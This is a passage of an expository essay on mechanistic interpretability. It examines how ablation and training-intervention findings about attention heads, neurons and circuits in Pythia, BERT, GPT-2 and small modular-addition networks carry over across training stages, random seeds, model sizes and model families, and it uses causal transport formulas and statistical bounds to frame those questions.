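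*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines five series of Pythia checkpoints and finds that the heads that support induction heads strengthen first. At about 1.07 billion tokens, the score for heads that attend to the previous token was 0.37, while the score for induction heads was 0.019. The induction score was 0.93 at the next stage, but in the 70-million-parameter model it later fell to 0.36, so a mechanism can weaken during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show that changes along only three dimensions of the weights account for the formation of an induction head in a simplified model.

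### Heads that help with ambiguous words

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) combined observation with ablation at each checkpoint. It studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the shared word's two meanings were in each of 504 sentence pairs. For each checkpoint, the researchers calculated how much of the variance in these ratings they could predict from the distance between the model's two representations of the word.

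At the end of training, the 14-million-parameter model accounted for 15 per cent of the variance and the 410-million-parameter model for 52 per cent. In both, performance changed sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, as certain attention heads began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarified it.

Changes in these heads' attention accounted for up to 77 per cent of the variance in performance over training. On its own, this is weak evidence that the heads matter, because the logarithm of the training step accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance in the smaller model. Almost anything that changed early in training and then levelled off would therefore correlate strongly with performance.

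The ablations are better evidence. At each checkpoint of the smaller model, Rivière and Trott disabled the attention patterns of two selected heads in the third layer, separately and together, and did the same with two other heads from that layer. Disabling the selected heads lowered the explained variance by 3 percentage points more than disabling the others did, which is substantial for a model that reaches only 15 per cent. In the larger model, the difference was about 0.1 points on average across layers, with no clear difference in the best-performing layer, perhaps because other heads did similar work.

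The results also show why the timing of an ablation matters. One of the two heads in the smaller model contributed more early in training and the other contributed more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". An experiment on the finished model alone would have underestimated the first head's role in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change in a small model trained on an artificial task. Ablating the direct contribution of the first layer's heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but those heads had helped to reduce the loss earlier.

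In both studies, the researchers ablated heads in saved checkpoints and did not continue training from the altered weights. The results show which heads each checkpoint was using, but not whether the ability would have developed without those heads.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) addressed that question for grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained copies of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In ordinary training, some of BERT's heads begin to attend from one word to another that is grammatically related to it, such as from "pencils" to "red" in "red pencils". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, then rose.

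To change syntactic attention, they altered the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds for each version. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks used to fine-tune the models.

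| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on missing words (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, but the fall in BLiMP accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67 supports only a weaker claim. Guessing would score 0.50, so the models still learned much of the grammar in some other way, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The penalty on syntactic attention may also have prevented useful attention that had little to do with grammar. Penalising attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate the two effects.

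Rewarding syntactic attention did not raise the BLiMP score, and the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities across ordinary runs with different seeds. Preventing it within a run, however, impaired grammar. Syntactic attention therefore had a causal effect at the individual level without explaining differences across the population of ordinary runs. A factor analysis of finished models would not have revealed its role, because nearly every ordinary run develops enough of it.

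The timing of the penalty also mattered. Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing it for much longer blocked its normal sudden appearance even after the penalty ended. Ending the penalty at around step 6,000, while the models were switching to an alternative strategy, produced the worst models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the alternative strategy faster without syntactic attention, so the two compete early in training.

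### Changing a run and changing a finished model

Ablating a component of a finished model leaves all the other weights fixed, so it shows what happens when a network that developed with the component loses it. When researchers instead suppress the component during training, the other weights can adapt, and the result shows whether training can produce the ability without that component.

The two experiments can disagree in either direction.

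| Ablating the component in the finished model | Suppressing it throughout training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The model uses the component, and training finds no equally good substitute |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy is normal | The model uses the component, but could have learned another method |
| Accuracy is normal | Accuracy falls | The component helped the ability to develop, and others later took over |
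| Accuracy is normal | Accuracy is normal | The component is unnecessary, or others can replace it at both stages |

Chen and colleagues mention another possible reason for the second row. A component may no longer help the finished model but still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes errors. An ablation alone can't rule this out. A model trained without the component wouldn't have this entanglement.

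Testing whether a component of model A helped produce the answer about the pencils requires an experiment on A's finished weights. Retraining A without the component would produce different weights, and therefore a different examinee under the narrow definition. Even if that examinee also solved the problem, A might still have used the component to solve it.

Training experiments are more relevant to how abilities come to vary together. If mutual growth is correct, for example, holding back arithmetic early in a run should slow the growth of other abilities. A researcher could train two copies from the same seed on the same batches, penalise a mechanism for arithmetic in only one, and compare their reading scores at every checkpoint. The researcher would need several pairs with different seeds, because small changes can make two runs diverge by chance. The penalty would also have to not affect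 reading at first, since otherwise a lower reading score could be its direct effect.

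## Applying a causal finding to other language models

Suppose that ablating one attention head lowers model A's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems by 12 percentage points. Predicting the drop in model B requires deciding which component of B, if any, corresponds to A's head. The head's layer and number don't identify that component, because all the heads in a layer receive the same input and the layer adds up their outputs. Two heads could swap places, along with their weights, without changing any of the model's answers. The fourth head in A's third layer therefore has no special relation to the fourth head in B's third layer, even if the two models differ only in their random seeds.

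### What makes two mechanisms the same

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways components of different models might correspond. The table illustrates them with heads that attend from each token to the previous one, which Trott calls 1-back heads.

| Correspondence | What the components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Both models have a head that attends to the previous token |
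| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | Both heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They occupy similar layers | Both heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways | Both heads supply information to an induction head |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry | Both heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

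Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the other four criteria as extra grounds for confidence. Induction heads meet most of these criteria. They appear at similar points in training in models of many sizes, depend on a head that attends to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths.

Trott examined two of the five correspondences, developmental and positional, in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. Each model processed sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. Each attention head's score was the average share of attention from a token to the one just before it.

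Strong 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Rivière and Trott found the same contrast for the heads that help with ambiguous words. Different seeds of that model improved on a similar schedule, but these heads were in different layers.

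Similar timing is not enough to show that an attention head in one model is the counterpart of a head in another. Trott reports that the growth curves of 1-back attention correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. But the growth curve of a 1-back head would probably also correlate strongly with that of any other kind of head that formed at about the same time. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend and did not ablate them. The study shows that these models develop a similar attention pattern at similar times, but not that ablating the heads would have similar effects in each model.

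Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether two people have the same attribute. *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2007) responds to Nesselroade and colleagues, who proposed using P-technique to find factors within each person. They would treat two people's factors as the same attributes if the correlations among the factors were the same for both people, even if different items measured the factors in each person.

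Borsboom and Dolan object that the same attributes can correlate differently in different people. Suppose adults shrink slightly as they age. Height and weight will then correlate positively over time in people who steadily lose weight, negatively in people who steadily gain it, and not at all in people whose weight only fluctuates, even though a tape measure measures height in all of them.

Equal correlations are also weak evidence that attributes are the same. John's mood and appetite might correlate at 0.5 over time, and so might Jane's anxiety and heart rate, but the attributes are different. Borsboom and Dolan instead require measurement invariance, which means that the loadings, intercepts and residual variances are the same in each person.

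This objection seems to apply to developmental and relational correspondence, which compare a component's relations to the training step or to other components. Whether two heads form at the same step may not show whether they do the same thing. For a component of a language model, the nearest equivalent of measurement invariance would be responding to the same input features and having the same effects on the output. This supports Trott's decision to put function first, and suggests that the other correspondences should add to our confidence only if we have some reason to expect them.

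### One behaviour from two algorithms

Two models can also behave identically without such counterparts. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12. Some of the networks used an algorithm called the Clock, and others used one called the Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90, for a total of 390 degrees. This is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock, so the answer is 1.

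The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of three o'clock. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies in the direction of nine o'clock. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8.

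Let a and b be the numbers to add, c a possible answer, and w the angle between neighbouring numbers. The score that each algorithm gives to c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score makes the network's answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. The factor is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

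Zhong and colleagues compared one network of each type in detail. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between a and b, and close to 1 if it does not.

| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

The last row shows why this matters for causal claims. Two networks had perfect scores, but the same intervention lowered the accuracy of one by 8.6 points and had no effect on the other, a difference nobody could have predicted from their accuracy.

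Small differences in design determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and those with mostly uniform attention the Pizza algorithm. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Others used neither, since only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles.

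A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the two algorithms are versions of one method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. McCracken and colleagues report that each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together once the numbers are suitably reordered. Several neurons with different orders together single out one answer, much as the two remainders do. They found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, at several depths. They compare the two algorithms to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

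Both descriptions can be correct, and the one a researcher needs depends on the intervention. McCracken and colleagues show that using more circles generally widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, so removing a circle should narrow the gap in either kind of network. But the two kinds differ in which sums they get wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. A claim that two models share a mechanism should therefore specify which interventions are expected to have the same effects in both.

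These networks are tiny and learned a single task. A language model learns addition alongside everything else, which might lead different models to learn the same method or a wider variety of methods.

### The transport formula

Once researchers have found a counterpart in B, they still have to decide whether the size of the effect carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can infer it in a new population by combining an experiment done elsewhere with observations of the new population. They complain that writers on generalisation usually list threats, or ways a result might fail to carry over, because this seems prudent and stating the assumptions under which it would carry over invites criticism.

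Their simplest formula for transport is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population. P(y|do(x),z) is the probability of outcome y in the original experiment among cases of type z, and P*(z) is the share of cases of that type in the new population. For example, if a drug trial enrolled mostly young people but mostly older people will take the drug, the formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of the people who will take the drug.

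With a language model, the cases can be items. Suppose the loss of 12 points in model A is an average of 20 points on problems with several steps and 4 points on problems with one step, in a set with equal numbers of each. Another benchmark has 20 per cent multi-step problems and 80 per cent single-step ones. The predicted loss for A on that benchmark is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 points

This corrects for the different mix of items, but it assumes that the multi-step problems in the new benchmark resemble those in the old one. That assumption can fail even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits, the small sets of connections that a model needs for a task, across variants of four tasks in three models. One variant might use an active sentence and another a passive one. Over 136 pairs of variants, a circuit found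 on one variant often failed to account for the same model's behaviour on the other. If the multi-step problems include two such variants, the 20-point loss is itself an average that depends on their proportions.

The amount of overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether either would work on the other variant. Median overlap, as a share of the two circuits' combined connections, was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. The search for circuits relied on an approximation, so some of the failures might reflect the method rather than a real difference in mechanism.

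Applying the formula to model B requires the much stronger assumption that the ablation would lower B's scores by the same 20 and 4 points. The table gives three possibilities, all compatible with B having the same scores as A before the ablation.

| Model B | Loss on multi-step problems | Loss on single-step problems | Average loss with a 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the head as A does | 20 | 4 | 7.2 |
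| Uses the head mainly for single-step problems | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Has another head that takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives 7.2 in every case, because nothing in it describes how B works. B's ordinary answers do not supply this information either, since B gave them with the head intact. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an effect as transportable only if the available information and assumptions allow a single value for it, and here they allow at least three. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that yields a transport formula whenever one exists, and gives examples of causal structures that have none. The procedure starts from a diagram of where the two populations might differ. Researchers who do not know whether A and B use the head in the same way have to mark that as a possible difference, and it is usually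 the main thing they want to find out.

A better choice of z can sometimes weaken the assumption. Distance irrelevance depends only on a network's outputs, so a researcher could use it to sort addition networks into Clock and Pizza without intervening on them. In a collection with one Pizza network for every three Clock networks, the average drop from keeping only the three main circles would be 0.25 × 8.6, or about 2.2 points, if all Pizza networks lose as much as the one Zhong and colleagues tested. This is still a strong assumption, but it is more plausible than assuming that all networks with perfect accuracy respond alike, and a researcher could check it by testing a few more networks of each type.

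Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that interpretability researchers treat the transfer of their findings as a question of this kind. They discuss experiments on models' refusal of harmful requests. If changing the activations in one layer makes a model refuse more often, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of that change under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals.

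When B's weights are public, the simplest solution is to repeat the ablation in B. Trott considers the objection that automated methods will make this so easy that nobody will need a theory of generalisation, and replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble one another. This seems right, but a direct experiment would still be better evidence about B than any inference from A. Transport matters most when researchers cannot access a model's weights, have not yet trained the model, or have too many models to test one by one.

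### Models that differ only in their seeds

Evidence on how often mechanisms recur across models is easiest to interpret when the models are nearly alike. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

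A neuron's highest correlation among tens of thousands will be fairly high even if the neuron has no real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the new highest correlation from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches correlated at 0.8 would qualify if its best matches among the mixed neurons correlated at 0.2.

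Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3 per cent, qualified as universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters but about 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

The low percentages show that a finding about a particular neuron will rarely have a direct counterpart in a model trained from another seed, but not that the models do 95 per cent or more of their work differently. Gurnee and colleagues point out that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. Two models could also carry the same information in different combinations of neurons, which a search for matching single neurons would miss.

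*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appeared early in training in five GPT-2 models, and that over 80 per cent of them remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions, so these neurons affect what the models predict as well as responding to the same text. But two neurons can respond to the same text, and both be useful, while contributing different amounts to performance on a given benchmark.

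The number of seeds also limits how much researchers can conclude. Suppose they train ten copies of a model from independently sampled seeds and find a mechanism in all ten. If a proportion p of all such seeds lack the mechanism, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10

If a fraction p of seeds lack the mechanism, the probability that ten randomly sampled seeds all have it is (1 − p)^10. This probability equals 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten successes out of ten are therefore consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 26 per cent of seeds lacking the mechanism.

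| Seeds tested, all with the mechanism | Largest share of seeds that could lack it, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first two rows correspond to the number of seeds per size in the GPT-2 and 1-back studies. Ten checkpoints from one run would not provide the same evidence as ten seeds, because the checkpoints are not independent. The calculation applies only to seeds of the same training recipe, so testing more seeds gives no bound for models with other data or architectures.

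A mechanism can also be present in every seed but vary in importance. Suppose that ablating it in ten seeds lowers their scores by an average of 12 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the drops are normally distributed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average drop over all seeds is about 9 to 15 points. The 95 per cent prediction interval for the drop in one new seed is much wider, at about 2.5 to 21.5 points. Testing more seeds would shrink the first interval towards a single number, but the second would never become much narrower than 4 to 20. We can therefore estimate the average effect in a population of models precisely and still be very uncertain about the effect in any one of them.

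### Sizes and stages of training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) carried out the most detailed study of models of different sizes, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They counted a set of connections as a circuit if the model kept at least 80 per cent of its performance when they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from an altered prompt.

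They studied four simple tasks, including the names task that Merullo and colleagues used, in which a model must continue the text with the name that appeared only once. The Pythia models do this in roughly three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped continue sequences such as numbers and days of the week until late in training, when a head in a later layer took over this function. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable through these changes.

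To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the heads thought to feed into it. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the step. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. It did not change dramatically when heads changed roles, and it was also high in the larger models. The claim that a Pythia model solves the names task in these steps therefore carries over from one checkpoint to another, although the particular head that copies the name may change.

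The agreement between model sizes was incomplete. The smallest model that learned the task did not use one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Ablating one head might therefore have less effect in a larger model, where more components contribute to the task.

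All the Pythia models were trained on the same data with a similar set-up, which could explain much of their agreement. Tigges and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether their results would hold in other model families. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends. GSM8K problems, which require multi-step mathematical reasoning, are harder tasks of this kind, so the results give only weak reason to expect models of different sizes to solve them in the same way.

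### Other families and closed models

In the names task, the effect of copy suppression heads also differs between model families. These heads lower the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. In the original analysis, which studied GPT-2 Small, they made performance worse by suppressing the right name. Tigges and colleagues found that they help in the Pythia models, because there they mainly suppress the wrong name, which has appeared twice.

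Ablating these heads should therefore raise GPT-2's score on the task and lower Pythia's. The heads match by Trott's functional standard because they do the same thing to repeated words in both families. But the effect of ablation on the score also depends on what the rest of the model is about to predict, so a researcher who applied the GPT-2 result to Pythia would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

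The item types that matter can also differ between models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in the strongest failures, the circuit found for each of two task variants does not work on the other. This happened in all three models on the names task, but only in Qwen2.5-7B on entity binding, which involves keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. A researcher using the transport formula for Qwen2.5-7B would therefore need to separate variants of entity binding that might safely count as one type in the other two models.

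Some broader findings have held in several model families. Language units mattered in all ten models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, although specialised reasoning units were much less consistent. As in the results on sizes and seeds, a general description of what models contain carries over better than a claim about particular components or the size of their effects. The calculation for ten seeds doesn't apply to these ten models, however, because they were not a random sample of a defined population and some may be related, as models on public leaderboards often are.

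Causal findings are harder still to apply to closed frontier models, the most capable commercial models, whose weights are secret. Sharkey and colleagues list work on a broader range of models and families among the open problems of interpretability. Outside researchers can measure how a closed model performs on each type of item, which helps them choose the weights in the transport formula, but they cannot ablate its components to check whether the effects are the same. The developer can do this and publish the results, as Anthropic did with the J-space experiments on Claude. However, those experiments do not establish whether other companies' models contain anything similar.

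One reason for optimism about applying a finding to other models is the hypothesis that larger models trained on more data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, which might lead them to similar mechanisms. Trott found that the growth of 1-back attention (attention to the previous token) was more alike between larger models than between smaller ones, and calls this possibly consistent with the hypothesis. But the largest of those models had only 410 million parameters, and 1-back attention is a very simple mechanism, so the result is not good evidence of how similarly frontier models reason.

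Outsiders can still test some claims about a closed model's algorithm through its answers. The Pizza algorithm implies that a network will be less certain when the two numbers are far apart on its circles, while the Clock algorithm does not. If a proposed mechanism for reasoning implied an equally distinctive pattern of errors, researchers could write test items to look for that pattern in any model that answers questions. Finding it would support the mechanism, though a different mechanism could produce the same errors. Not finding it would be good evidence that the model works another way, if the mechanism should have made mistakes on those items.
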